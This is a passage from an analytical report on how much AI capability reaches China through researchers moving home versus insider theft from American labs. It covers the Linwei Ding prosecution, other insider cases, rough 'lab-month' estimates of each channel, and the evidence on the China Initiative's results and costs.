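Prosecutors charged Ding with four counts of trade secret theft in March 2024. In February 2025 they expanded the charges to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage. They told the jury that the documents let him "skip huge parts of the design process" for an AI supercomputer.

His lawyers replied that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). They also said he had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents. An expert witness for the defence thought it very implausible that anyone could rebuild Google's system from the 105 documents. In January 2026 the jury took about three hours to convict him on all 14 counts. An FBI official, quoted in the US Department of Justice's *Former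 Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage convictions on 20 August, less than seven months after the verdict. He ruled that prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit China's government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He upheld the theft convictions. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes him describing the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

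Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September to about a year in prison and restitution of roughly $190,000. Prosecutors had asked for 70 months and the defence for three months at home, according to The Epoch Times' *窃取谷歌AI机密 美华裔工程师入狱* (2026). That article reports a sentence of a year and a day, while Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, and Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) report a year minus a day. The difference could matter to Ding, a green card holder, because immigration law is much harsher on theft sentences of a year or more.

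The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage charges, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. It said Zhisuan had knowingly engaged in or benefited from significant trade secret theft, but the government can impose such sanctions without proving its case to a jury.

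On the present evidence, Ding's case is best classed as theft for private gain. He had already been uploading files for three months when Yuan asked about Moma, which is the closest the evidence comes to a request from a Chinese company. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding forwarded the alleged secrets to anyone or opened the files after uploading them. He may have shared some of what he knew in meetings, as any former Google engineer could. The best-documented theft from an American AI company may therefore have moved very little capability to China.

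### Other insider cases

No government agency seems to publish a list of insider thefts at AI companies, and many disputes end in private settlements, so the table lists only some of the best-known cases. Most involve self-driving car companies, which began suing over AI secrets years before language models became valuable.

| Former employer | Person | Where the person went or planned to go | Link to China | Legal action |
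|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, AI chips | Linwei Ding | Own start-up in China | Chinese start-ups; state benefit alleged but not proved | Convicted of theft in 2026, appeals pending |
| Apple, self-driving cars | Xiaolang Zhang | XPeng, a Chinese carmaker | Rival firm | Pleaded guilty in 2022 |
| Apple, self-driving cars | Jizhong Chen | Had applied to a Chinese self-driving company | Rival firm | Charged in 2019 |
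| Apple, self-driving cars | Weibao Wang | A Chinese self-driving company | Rival firm | Charged in 2023, after leaving for China |
| Tesla, self-driving cars | Guangzhi Cao | XPeng | Rival firm | Civil suit, settled in 2021 |
| Google, self-driving cars | Anthony Levandowski | Own start-up, then Uber | None | Pleaded guilty in 2020, pardoned in 2021 |
| xAI, language models | Xuechen Li | OpenAI | None alleged | Civil suit filed in 2025 |

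Not every case in the table is a proven theft. Tesla's suit ended without a finding against Cao, and XPeng denied wrongdoing. In five of the seven cases the person was going to a Chinese company, but prosecutors alleged only in Ding's case that the theft was meant to benefit the Chinese state. The FBI called his conviction the first for AI-related espionage, but it no longer stands. If the FBI was right and no other conviction has followed, there is currently no standing conviction for AI-related espionage.

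Cases in neighbouring industries are also mixed. Chenguang Gong, an engineer in California, was sentenced to 46 months in prison for taking secret technology for detecting missile launches, according to the US Department of Justice's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*. He had repeatedly applied to Chinese talent programmes. By contrast, The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case* reports that an Israeli citizen in Arizona pleaded guilty to conspiring to steal semiconductor design data.

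### The argument for a state-directed system

Some analysts think that looking at moves and thefts one at a time hides the state's role. Hannas, formerly the CIA's senior expert on open sources about China, and his colleagues describe a system that Beijing has built over decades. In 1994 the government began subsidising short visits home by overseas scholars, and in 2001 it encouraged them to serve China "by multiple means" while living abroad. A programme for overseas Chinese had brought in about 18,000 technology projects by 2018. The state also funds scientists who keep one base in China and another abroad, and works with a network of overseas scientists' associations.

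The physicist Duan Luming had such a relationship for 17 years before he moved to Tsinghua in 2018, and looking only at the move would miss it. He entered a talent programme of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in 2001, while he was a postdoctoral researcher in California, and helped set up a quantum centre at Tsinghua in 2010, while he was a professor in Michigan.

In 2020 Christopher Wray, then head of the FBI, said the bureau was opening a new counterintelligence investigation involving China roughly every ten hours, according to California Insider. That is nearly 900 a year. Chinese companies can also organise theft themselves. In November 2026 a jury convicted Huawei of conspiring to steal trade secrets but acquitted it of racketeering, the most serious charge, according to Evertiq's *Huawei convicted of stealing trade secret* (2026).

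Wray's figure is weak evidence about AI labs because it covers every industry and counts investigations opened rather than thefts found. Prosecutors have also struggled with cases they pursued for years. In July 2026, the Justice Department dropped a 15-year-old espionage case against a group of Chinese steel companies a few days into the trial, according to Law360's *DOJ Drops Trade Secrets Case Against DuPont Rival Mid-Trial*. This does not show that nobody stole DuPont's secrets, since prosecutors can drop a case for reasons unrelated to guilt.

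Paying for cooperation is different from ordering theft. Gao Huajian, the main example Hannas and colleagues use, trained 35 doctoral students and 37 postdoctoral researchers abroad, more than 20 of whom became prominent in China. Hannas and colleagues describe scientists like him as helping China on their own initiative, without explicitly acting for any government. Their help may benefit China a great deal, but most of it is ordinary academic work.

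China's commerce ministry says the country's AI achievements have nothing to do with stolen trade secrets, but it would presumably say so even if they did. DeepSeek's staff records are better evidence that much of the progress is domestic.

The two sides disagree partly about what "directed" means. Hannas and colleagues make a good case that the Chinese state encourages and pays for the transfer of knowledge. Showing that it directs thefts from AI labs would take something like a list of files an official had asked for, or a payment that depended on their delivery. The public record of the cases in the table seems to contain neither. Intelligence agencies may have such evidence and keep it secret, but the incentives alone don't show direction, because they also reach thousands of scientists who steal nothing.

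### Reasoning about undetected theft

Ding might well have got away with the theft if nobody had told Google about his presentation. Other thieves presumably have got away with it. A company may never notice a theft, or may settle quietly to protect its reputation. Prosecutors may be unable to get evidence that is in China, and intelligence officers may prefer to watch a suspect rather than arrest him. The number of known cases is therefore a minimum for the number of actual thefts, provided it includes only thefts that a court has found or a defendant has admitted.

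The known cases give a minimum number of thefts, but they can't be used to estimate the total because nobody knows what share of thefts becomes public. It could be one in two or one in a hundred, and it must differ between kinds of thief. Ding advertised his Google experience on a stage in Beijing, which a trained agent would not do, so his case is little evidence of how often Google would catch someone more careful.

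An analyst can still work out how much the lack of known cases shows. Suppose no theft from an American AI lab has been publicly proved to be the work of a state, and that each state theft has the same independent chance of becoming public. The table gives the number of thefts at which the chance of seeing no public case would fall below 5 per cent.

| Chance that any one theft becomes public | Number of thefts that would make a complete absence of public cases unlikely |
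|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |

The absence of known cases is reassuring only if detection is good. If each theft had a 1 per cent chance of exposure, even 200 thefts could leave no public trace. The figures are not estimates of how many thefts have happened, since zero is possible in every row.

Labs can measure part of that chance. A security team could ask trusted employees to copy harmless marked files in different ways, including Ding's slow method with a notes app, and count how many attempts set off an alert. This would measure whether the lab notices a theft, but not whether the public hears of it.

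Labs could also estimate how many thieves they miss by comparing two ways of finding them. Suppose internal alerts identify ten thieves and outside tips identify eight, with four people on both lists. Alerts caught four of the eight people identified by tips, which suggests that they catch about half of all thieves and that there are about 20 in total. The lab knows of 14, so it has probably missed about six. This estimate assumes that the two methods work independently. If both mainly catch careless people, the true total is higher.

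Investigators can also look for signs of theft in Chinese products. Similar performance is poor evidence because good engineers often reach the same solution independently. A Chinese chip that reproduced an unpublished mistake in one of Google's designs would be much stronger evidence, though investigators would still have to find out whether the mistake came from a copied file or from someone's memory.

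The number of Chinese-born staff doesn't show how much theft occurs. Multiplying it by an assumed rate of theft gives an estimate that depends entirely on the assumption and leaves out thieves like Levandowski, who was born in Belgium.

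## Comparing the two channels in one estimate

Outsiders can't observe how much a Chinese lab gains from the researchers it hires or from stolen files, but a rough estimate can show how large each gain might be and which unknowns matter most. We measure both gains in lab-months. One lab-month means that one Chinese lab reaches a result one month sooner than it otherwise would, so two labs that each save three months gain six lab-months in total.

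In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) studied how labs could protect their unpublished methods and chose not to quantify the theft of any of them. Their caution is reasonable. Every input below is an assumption, and a reader who disagrees with one can replace it and redo the calculation.

### Low, middle and high cases

For mobility, the estimate multiplies the number of researchers who leave leading American labs for China each year by the months each would save alone, then reduces the result because a second person from the same team adds less and because knowledge goes out of date. For theft, it multiplies the yearly chance of a serious theft by the months that theft would save.

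| | Low | Middle | High | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers moving from leading US labs each year | 5 | 15 | 40 | Assumed |
| Months each would save alone | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | Assumed |
| Share left after overlap | 40% | 60% | 80% | Assumed |
| Share left after ageing | 50% | 75% | 90% | Assumed |
| Mobility, lab-months a year | 0.1 | 3.4 | 29 | Calculated |
| Chance of a serious theft in a year | 2% | 15% | 50% | Assumed |
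| Months it would save one lab | 1 | 6 | 12 | Assumed |
| Theft, lab-months a year | 0.02 | 0.9 | 6 | Calculated |

The middle figure of 15 researchers is half the number that headhunters reported moving from the United States in a year. AI Directory's *China draws AI researchers back from Silicon Valley* mentions people leaving Google DeepMind and OpenAI, but the share of the headhunters' recruits who came from such labs is unknown.

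The half-month saved by each is a guess. In the invented example of the eight training methods, an engineer saved her new employer seven weeks on one project. But a lab runs many projects at once, and finishing one early brings the next model forward only if the others were waiting for it.

The reductions come from simple examples. If three people arrive from one team and each after the first adds half as much as the one before, together they count as 1.75 people, or a little under 60 per cent of three. If half of what a researcher brings is lasting skill and the other half is specific knowledge that loses half its value before she can use it, 75 per cent of the total value remains.

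A serious theft here means a directed one that transfers a leading lab's weights, training code or core methods to a Chinese lab. Linwei Ding's theft would not count, since it seems to have been for private gain.

There is little evidence on how often serious thefts happen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights up to December 2025. That would support the low case if victims reliably noticed and reported thefts. For *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, Dean (2025) polled security professionals and found strong agreement that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. If they meant an 80 per cent chance over five years, the annual chance is about 28 per cent. The middle case uses roughly half of that, because the thief might be a country other than China or the files might never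 reach a lab that could use them.

Dean assumed Chinese labs would trail the best unreleased American models by six months, so a theft saves them six months. In the high case, the thief also gets code and research notes that help with more than one generation of models.

In the middle case, mobility brings Chinese labs nearly four times as much as theft. The high case for mobility, 29 lab-months a year, is probably too high. A recruiter quoted in ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) thinks only about a dozen Chinese companies can sustain heavy spending on pre-training. Spread across 12 companies, the high case would save each one 2.4 months every year. DeepSeek, which hires very few returnees, should then have fallen well behind Tencent, but the two were level in web coding in November.

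### The assumption that decides the answer

The next table shows both estimates when one input changes at a time and the others stay at their middle values. Each cell gives mobility first and theft second, in lab-months a year.

| Input changed | At its low value | At its high value |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers moving each year | 1.1 and 0.9 | 9.0 and 0.9 |
| Months each would save alone | 0.7 and 0.9 | 6.8 and 0.9 |
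| Overlap | 2.3 and 0.9 | 4.5 and 0.9 |
| Ageing | 2.3 and 0.9 | 4.1 and 0.9 |
| Chance of a serious theft | 3.4 and 0.12 | 3.4 and 3.0 |
| Months a theft would save | 3.4 and 0.15 | 3.4 and 1.8 |

Of these changes, only lowering the time each returnee saves to a tenth of a month makes theft the larger channel. The two channels are equal when a returnee working alone would save about four days. If an engineer from OpenAI or Google DeepMind typically saves a Chinese lab more than that, and the other inputs stay at their middle values, mobility is the larger channel. Nobody has measured how much time a returnee saves. American labs could estimate it by asking their managers how a recruit from a rival changed the list of planned experiments.

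The sum assumes that stolen files reach only one lab, but a state that ordered the theft could share them with others. If four labs each saved six months, the middle figure for theft would rise to 3.6 lab-months, slightly more than the figure for mobility. Returnees' knowledge spreads too, because researchers in China often change employers. ChinaTechNews reports that nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's Seed team in a year and that about 30 of them went to Tencent.

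Theft might also be continuous. Dean assumed that about 0.5 per cent of the roughly 1,000 people with broad access to a leading lab's methods were passing on secrets, a rate he based loosely on the number of spies in the Manhattan Project. Such people would not need to copy files. According to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*, federal prosecutors have accused a former OpenAI engineer of hiding a recorder in an executive conference room. Whoever the recordings were for, a recorder there could pick up plans that appear in no code.

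If five employees leaked all year, and each were worth as much as a returnee whose knowledge never ages, they would save a Chinese lab 1.5 months a year after the same reduction for overlap. Dean expected about 2,000 people to have such access by 2026 and 1 per cent of them to be compromised. Those 20 people would save six months a year, well above the middle estimate for mobility. But a wartime weapons project is a poor guide to a modern company, and there is no public evidence of such a group in any AI lab.

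### What America gains from those who stay

Most Chinese-origin researchers in America stay there, and the estimate should count their work as a gain for America. Of the 87 researchers in the Carnegie follow-up who stayed in America, three founded start-ups there, according to Sheehan and Zhuang. The New York Times reports a joke at Meta that new AI staff should know both Hack, the company's programming language, and Mandarin. The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours restraint in foreign policy, argues that restrictions risk weakening America's research system more than they weaken China.

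Matt Sheehan argued in Nikkei Asia that theft could hardly match these researchers' contribution, which he put at a quarter to a third of US AI research. That share can be converted into roughly the same unit. If a lab lost that share of its research effort and replaced nobody, 12 months of work would take 16 to 18 months. The contribution is worth four to six months a year at each lab, or 20 to 30 lab-months a year across five leading American labs. Using the 15 to 20 per cent estimated for GPT-5's technical staff instead gives about 10 to 15 lab-months.

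These figures are probably too high because a lab would replace some of the people it lost, although the replacements might be less able. Even so, the gain is at least twice the 4.3 lab-months that China gets from both channels in the middle case. In the high case, China's gain of about 35 lab-months would be larger. The comparison is approximate because a month gained at the frontier may be worth more or less than a month gained catching up.

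Sheehan admitted that nobody can know what percentage of these researchers are spying, but his conclusion holds fairly well without that figure. Chinese labs would need nearly two successful thefts a year, each worth six months, to cancel even the lowest estimate of the American gain, and five to cancel the highest. One can doubt that thefts are so frequent without knowing how many people are spying. The argument is weaker if several labs share what is stolen each time.

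But a large benefit does not show that the losses are small. Suppose an American lab gains five months of progress a year from its Chinese-origin staff and loses secrets that save a Chinese rival six months. The lab should still hire and keep these researchers because of the benefit, but it should also stop the theft and base its spending on code security on the size of the loss.

Sheehan's comparison is most useful against proposals to exclude Chinese researchers altogether, which would give up the benefit in order to reduce the loss. Exclusion would also leave other routes open, such as hacking. In early 2023, according to The New York Times, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details about the design of its technology.

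Other analysts think theft matters much more. Tromblay (2025), writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, calls insiders the most damaging route for Chinese economic espionage. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI industry secure unreleased models is a national security priority* cites an FBI estimate that Chinese intellectual property theft and corporate espionage cost American companies nearly $600 billion a year. That total covers every industry and can't be converted into months at an AI lab.

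America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that a Chinese campaign of theft and sabotage has kept the country's AI developers from falling irrecoverably behind. Its disagreement with Sheehan is partly about definitions, because it counts distillation as part of the campaign. The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10000 vulnerabilities* reports that a White House memorandum in April also accused China of extracting American labs' capabilities on an industrial scale. The estimate leaves out distillation because it belongs to neither channel. Distillation could be larger than both channels, and American labs would have to control access to their models to fight it.

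### Rare thefts with very large effects

An average can hide the danger of a rare event. In the middle case, theft yields nothing in 85 years out of 100 and six months in each of the other 15. But a thief who took an unreleased model together with its training code and experiment records might save four Chinese labs a year each. That single theft would provide 48 lab-months, as much as mobility provides in 14 years in the middle case. A government might sensibly spend heavily to prevent it even if the average yearly loss were low, just as people insure their houses against fire.

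Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs* goes further and argues that America's entire investment in AI would count for nothing if China could steal the weights or the key methods. This depends on some future model being so powerful that whoever holds it gains a decisive advantage. If such a model is built, months of work are the wrong unit, because a copy could itself do much of the later research.

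The best historical evidence partly supports the objection. Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, examined information that East German informants sent from the West between 1970 and 1989. They compared productivity, meaning output from a given amount of labour and capital, across industries. They estimated that without the espionage, East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War. A relatively small number of high-quality pieces of information accounted for most of the gain.

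Barcelona School of Economics' *The benefits of industrial espionage* warns against applying the result directly to modern economies, because East Germany had a planned economy and faced extensive trade embargoes. East Germany could also hardly recruit engineers from West German companies, so it had to use spies to get what a Chinese lab can often get by hiring.

Stolen methods can be more valuable than stolen weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that better methods halved the computing language models needed for a given level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. A lab that obtained six months of such progress could therefore reach the same performance with about two-fifths less computing. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Anyone who stole it before publication could have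 improved every model they trained afterwards, but would have had an advantage over other labs only until the method became public.

The usual reply to the objection is that using stolen files takes skilled people. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues agree that a training recipe is useful only to someone with enough computing power, data and engineering talent, though a thief without them could sell it to someone who has them. A thief can run a finished model immediately, but extending it is harder because the code may depend on chips and internal tools that the new lab lacks. A former employee who knows the code could save the lab months of confusion, so a theft and a lawful hire together may be worth more than the sum of the two.

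The reply would be strong for a country with few AI researchers, but it is much weaker for China, where several labs already build models close to the frontier. Glitz and Meyersson found the largest returns from espionage in industries that were already close to the West German frontier. The need for skilled people therefore limits how many organisations could use stolen technology, but it does little to limit the strongest Chinese labs.

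Mobility can also have rare, large effects. Yang Zhilin's company, Moonshot, may have done more for Chinese AI than dozens of typical returnees. The estimate counts only people leaving jobs at leading labs, so it would exclude Yang, who had only been an intern at Google and Meta, according to The Straits Times' *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026). If one in a hundred returning graduates founded such a company, the average from most samples would not include that effect.

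### A China that trains its own researchers

If a dozen Chinese labs each do 12 months of work a year, they do 144 lab-months in total. Mobility and theft together save about 3 per cent of that in the middle case and only about a quarter in the high case. The labs also learn from published papers, open models and distillation, so the rest is not all Chinese invention, but Chinese researchers still have to turn that material into working models.

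China has many people who can do this. According to 凤凰网, it awarded about 1.7 million bachelor's degrees in science and engineering in 2020, compared with 500,000 in the United States. City AM reports that China now has more active AI researchers than the United States, Britain and the rest of Europe combined. DeepSeek has recruited mostly from this pool.

This supply probably lowers the value of an average returnee, because a colleague who never left may already know much of what she knows. Its effect on the value of theft is less certain. Better Chinese labs can make better use of stolen files, but they have less to gain from copying American work as they approach the frontier.

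Tencent hired roughly 30 specialists from ByteDance's Seed team in a year, about as many as the headhunters moved from the entire United States. Even if the United States had stopped all of those returns, Tencent could still have hired all 30 people from Seed.

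## What the China Initiative found and what it cost

The United States has already tried a counterintelligence programme built around one country. Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched the China Initiative in November 2018, and the Justice Department ended it in February 2022. It affected many more university scientists than AI engineers, but no other programme provides better evidence of what this approach finds and what harm it does.

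### Aims and choice of cases

The Department of Justice wanted the programme to prosecute trade secret theft, hacking and economic espionage, but also to protect critical infrastructure from risky foreign investment and compromised supply chains, and to counter covert influence. The department never published a definition of a China Initiative case, so prosecutors could apply the label to almost any case with a link to China.

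At universities, investigators often began with a scientist's ties to China and then looked for an offence. Researchers who apply for federal grants must list their other posts and funding. Someone who leaves out a part-time post in Wuhan may have committed fraud or made a false statement, and prosecutors can bring charges without showing that any secret left the country. Officials called these "research integrity" cases.

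In 2020 prosecutors also charged several visiting researchers with hiding links to the Chinese military on their visa forms. They dropped five cases the next year, after FBI analysts had warned that belonging to the army's civilian service was an unreliable sign of deception and an even weaker sign of technology transfer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why Trump’s anti-spy ‘China Initiative’ is unraveling* (2021).

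The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, began its own investigations in 2018. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) reports that they involved at least 214 scientists by July 2021, and that about 90 per cent of cases concerned money or activities in China. Some scientists lost their funding or their jobs, but few faced criminal charges. Writers often treat these investigations as part of the China Initiative, which a different agency ran.

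### Cases, defendants and verdicts

MIT Technology Review made the fullest public count of China Initiative cases in December 2021. It found at least 150 defendants in 77 cases, according to AAJA Voices' *It won’t take long until it’s my turn*. Only 19 of the 77 cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, which covers ordinary trade secret theft as well as espionage. Another 23 were research integrity cases, a category that made up about half of the new cases in 2020. Nearly 90 per cent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage.

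About three-quarters of the cases had not led to a conviction by then, partly because some were still in the courts and some defendants were in China, beyond the reach of American prosecutors.

Xie and colleagues write that the Initiative openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and charged two dozen. The figure of two dozen fits the magazine's count of research integrity cases, but the 150 looks like its total for defendants of every kind, including hackers and company employees.

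The heritage figure can't show by itself whether prosecutors were biased. A programme that looks for links to China will mostly find people of Chinese heritage, even if other people steal just as often. The trend also began before the programme. *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”*, which inferred ethnicity from names, found that people of Chinese descent made up 17 per cent of those charged under the Economic Espionage Act from 1997 to 2009 and 52 per cent afterwards. More theft for Chinese companies or more investigation of it could explain that rise. Court records can't separate the two explanations because they leave out thieves nobody investigated.

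### Gang Chen and Xu Yanjun

Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, became the best-known example of a failed case. Federal agents arrested him in January 2021, and prosecutors accused him of hiding ties to Chinese institutions when he applied for a Department of Energy grant in 2017. His laboratory closed and his research group dispersed. Prosecutors dropped all the charges a year after his arrest. According to the American Institute of Physics, Chen argued that they had failed to obtain and hand over evidence that the Energy Department never expected him to disclose those ties.

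Other academic cases failed in court. A judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee in 2021. A jury convicted Feng Tao of the University of Kansas on four counts. The trial judge reversed three of them, as Robitzski reports in *Department of Justice Ends Controversial China Initiative*, and an appeals court overturned the fourth in 2024. Gorski and Toomey (2021), lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union, described both cases as employment or administrative matters that the government had turned into crimes.

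Prosecutors did win a conviction against Charles Lieber, a leading Harvard chemist who is not of Chinese heritage. He had lied to the FBI about his ties to China and left income from a Chinese university off his tax returns, according to Axios' *DOJ’s China Initiative under scrutiny as cases fall apart*. In 2025 he took a post in Shenzhen.

The case of Xu Yanjun, an officer in China's Ministry of State Security, was much stronger. In 2017 he arranged for an engineer at GE Aviation to give a talk in Nanjing, then pressed him for details of the company's jet engine technology. The FBI found out about the trip and persuaded the engineer to help lure Xu to Belgium, where police arrested him in April 2018. An American jury convicted Xu of attempted economic espionage in 2021, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

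Xu was arrested seven months before the Initiative began, so the FBI caught him without a special programme. Agents relied on the engineer, who was born in China, and they may find it harder to get such help if Chinese-born employees come to fear the FBI.

### The survey of 1,304 scientists

Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 academics of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 per cent wanted to avoid applying for more, mostly because they feared legal liability for mistakes on forms. Even so, 89 per cent of all respondents wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

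These figures probably exaggerate how widespread the fear was. The Asian American Scholar Forum, a group formed in response to Chen's arrest, distributed the survey through its own members and 11 Chinese-American professional associations. Frightened scientists had more reason to answer, and Xie and colleagues acknowledge that bias. Government investigations were also only one cause of the fear. Asked why they felt unsafe, 67 per cent of respondents named investigations and 65 per cent named anti-Asian hate and violence.

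In another survey, from 2021, about 51 per cent of Chinese scientists and 12 per cent of other scientists reported considerable fear of US government surveillance, according to *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024). *Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) cites the same survey's finding that 16 per cent of American scientists who had recently done research involving China had unexpectedly ended or suspended a collaboration there. About three-fifths of those who had done so blamed the Initiative, or roughly one in ten of the scientists with recent research involving China.

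### Departures and research output after 2018

Any study of the Initiative's effects has to separate them from those of the pandemic, which began about a year after the launch, and of the growing appeal of jobs in China. The main studies tried to do this in different ways.

| Study | Groups compared | Main result | Separation from the pandemic | Separation from China's pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
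| Xie and colleagues | US-based scientists with Chinese surnames, before and after 2018 | Moves to China rose from 1,062 in 2018 to 1,490 in 2021 | None | Only the earlier trend |
| Jia and colleagues | US life scientists with co-authors in China and those with co-authors in other countries | 10% fewer citations | Decline began in 2019 | Few of the scientists moved |
| Flynn and colleagues | Ethnically Chinese graduate students and others | 15% less likely to start a US doctorate; 4% less likely to stay after one | Changes measured from 2016 to 2019 | Students went to other English-speaking countries instead |
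| Aghion and colleagues | Researchers in China with US co-authors and those with European ones | 6% fewer citations | Both groups lived through China's lockdowns | Both groups already worked in China |

The departure counts that people often quote against the Initiative are the weakest part of this evidence. The 75 per cent rise after 2018 covers departures to all countries, according to the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' *Reverse Brain Drain?*. In the yearly figures in Xie and colleagues' preprint, moves to China grew by about 14 per cent a year from 2010 to 2018 and about 12 per cent a year from 2018 to 2021. The growth rate did rise in engineering and computer science, from about 12 to 15 per cent, but that amounts to only about 20 additional people in 2021. Travel restrictions may have kept more people from moving.

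The AI researcher Song-Chun Zhu's move to China shows how hard it is to explain a single departure. When he announced he would leave the University of California, Los Angeles, a widely shared Chinese article thanked Donald Trump and the Initiative for sending people like him home. But China also offered him the chance to lead a new institute working on artificial general intelligence. Hannas and colleagues note that he and other prominent returnees had worked with Chinese institutions for years before moving.

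*Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (2024) looks at 1,078 computer science professors of Chinese descent in the United States. About half had joined American faculties since 2018, which the paper treats as a sign that tensions had driven out senior people. But the paper also reports that the group grew by around 10 per cent a year. At that rate it would nearly double in seven years, so about half its members would be recent arrivals even if nobody had left.

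Flynn and colleagues provide better evidence of lost talent. They found that students from China, and ethnically Chinese students from elsewhere, became more likely to choose other English-speaking countries over the United States. China's pull can't easily explain this shift, especially among students who weren't from China. But the shift began around 2016, before the Initiative, so hostile politics and other policies must account for some of it.

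The fall in citations that Jia and colleagues found is harder to interpret. The number of medical and life science papers fell by only about 2 per cent. Some citations may have been lost because Chinese scientists cited American work less, as Flynn and colleagues found, rather than because the research got worse. But the 12 scientists whom Jia and colleagues interviewed described losses including suspended grants, fewer Chinese students and projects they no longer dared to start. All this concerns medical and life sciences after the NIH investigations, so it gives little idea of the effect on AI.

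The restrictions also hurt Chinese research. Aghion and colleagues estimate that without them, researchers in China would have published about 72,000 papers in top journals in 2021 instead of 60,000. The estimate is rough and covers all the Trump administration's 2018 restrictions on joint research, including the NIH investigations. A supporter of the Initiative could count the lost papers as a success, although China's output kept rising.

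### The arguments over its value

Supporters of the initiative point to the scale of Chinese espionage. In January 2022 the FBI's director said more than 2,000 investigations concerned Chinese government attempts to steal American information and technology, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2025). Supporters also argue that prosecutions deter theft and make universities take disclosure seriously. Disclosure matters because a funder that doesn't know about a researcher's second laboratory can't tell whether it is paying for the same work twice.

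Nobody seems to have measured the Initiative's deterrent effect. One thief's timing is poor evidence that it deterred others, though a supporter might point to Linwei Ding, whose first upload from Google came three months after the Initiative ended. Prosecutors later charged him without a special programme.

Critics say the programme found too little to justify the harm. Thorp (2022) wrote in *The China Initiative must end* that the programme had produced little or no evidence of trade secrets reaching China prematurely. Thorp edits the Science journals, whose contributors include many of the scientists affected. His judgement fits the university cases better than the corporate ones. Some analysts who take Chinese technology transfer seriously also object to the grant cases. Hannas and colleagues want the government to stop prosecuting "marginal infractions" and to give top foreign scientists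 faster citizenship. Emily Weinstein, then an analyst at Georgetown University, argued that officials should handle research integrity separately from espionage.

The evidence supports the critics on the university cases. Few of them alleged theft, several collapsed, and the campaign frightened many people who were never accused. The evidence does not show that prosecuting trade secret theft was a mistake. How much the initiative damaged American science is less certain, because the best studies measure the effects of the broader tensions of those years rather than the Justice Department's programme alone.

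Checking grant forms, the main tool in the university cases, would also have been nearly useless at an AI company, because most engineers at Google or OpenAI don't apply for federal grants. It would not have exposed Ding or stopped a lawful move like Yao Shunyu's to Tencent.

### Attempts to revive it

When the Justice Department ended the programme, it said a review had found a "harmful perception" of bias, according to the Brennan Center, a legal institute that opposed the Initiative. Republicans in Congress soon tried to restore it. "We'd like to bring it back," Michael McCaul, then chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, told NOTUS. The House passed a bill in September 2024 to create a similar programme, but it did not become law.

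Supporters then tried to restore the programme's policies through the 2026 budget. In September 2025 the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 28 for a spending package with instructions to do so, but House lawmakers withdrew that language in January 2026 (Samson, 2026, *House drops effort to revive China Initiative*). The instructions, quoted in a letter from Chu and Hirono, two Democratic members of Congress, called for an office to counter Chinese espionage and influence against businesses, research institutions and universities.

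Some lawyers think the government has restarted the programme without the name. *Trump’s crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say* (Samson, 2026) quotes Robert Fisher, a former prosecutor who defended Gang Chen, as saying in June 2026 that the country was "clearly in an era of China Initiative 2.0". Fisher added that most of the investigations had not yet led to formal charges. A count of prosecutions would miss most of the activity he described, and outsiders can't yet check how much it has grown.

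The World Socialist Web Site's *Campus police report sheds new light on suicide* (2026) reports that the administration has prosecuted five Chinese researchers at the University of Michigan. The charges mainly concerned biological materials rather than trade secrets. By December 2026, Congress had not restored the China Initiative, and the Justice Department had not announced a successor under that name.

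## Choosing safeguards: nationality, conduct or access

A lab that wants to stop theft can exclude or vet people based on where they come from, watch all its staff for suspicious conduct, or limit what any employee can access or copy. The China Initiative's university cases relied heavily on ties to one country. AI companies now use all three methods, and some American officials have proposed barring foreign staff from the most advanced models. The methods differ greatly in how many thieves they would find and how many innocent people they would harm.

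### Screening 10,000 people for ten thieves

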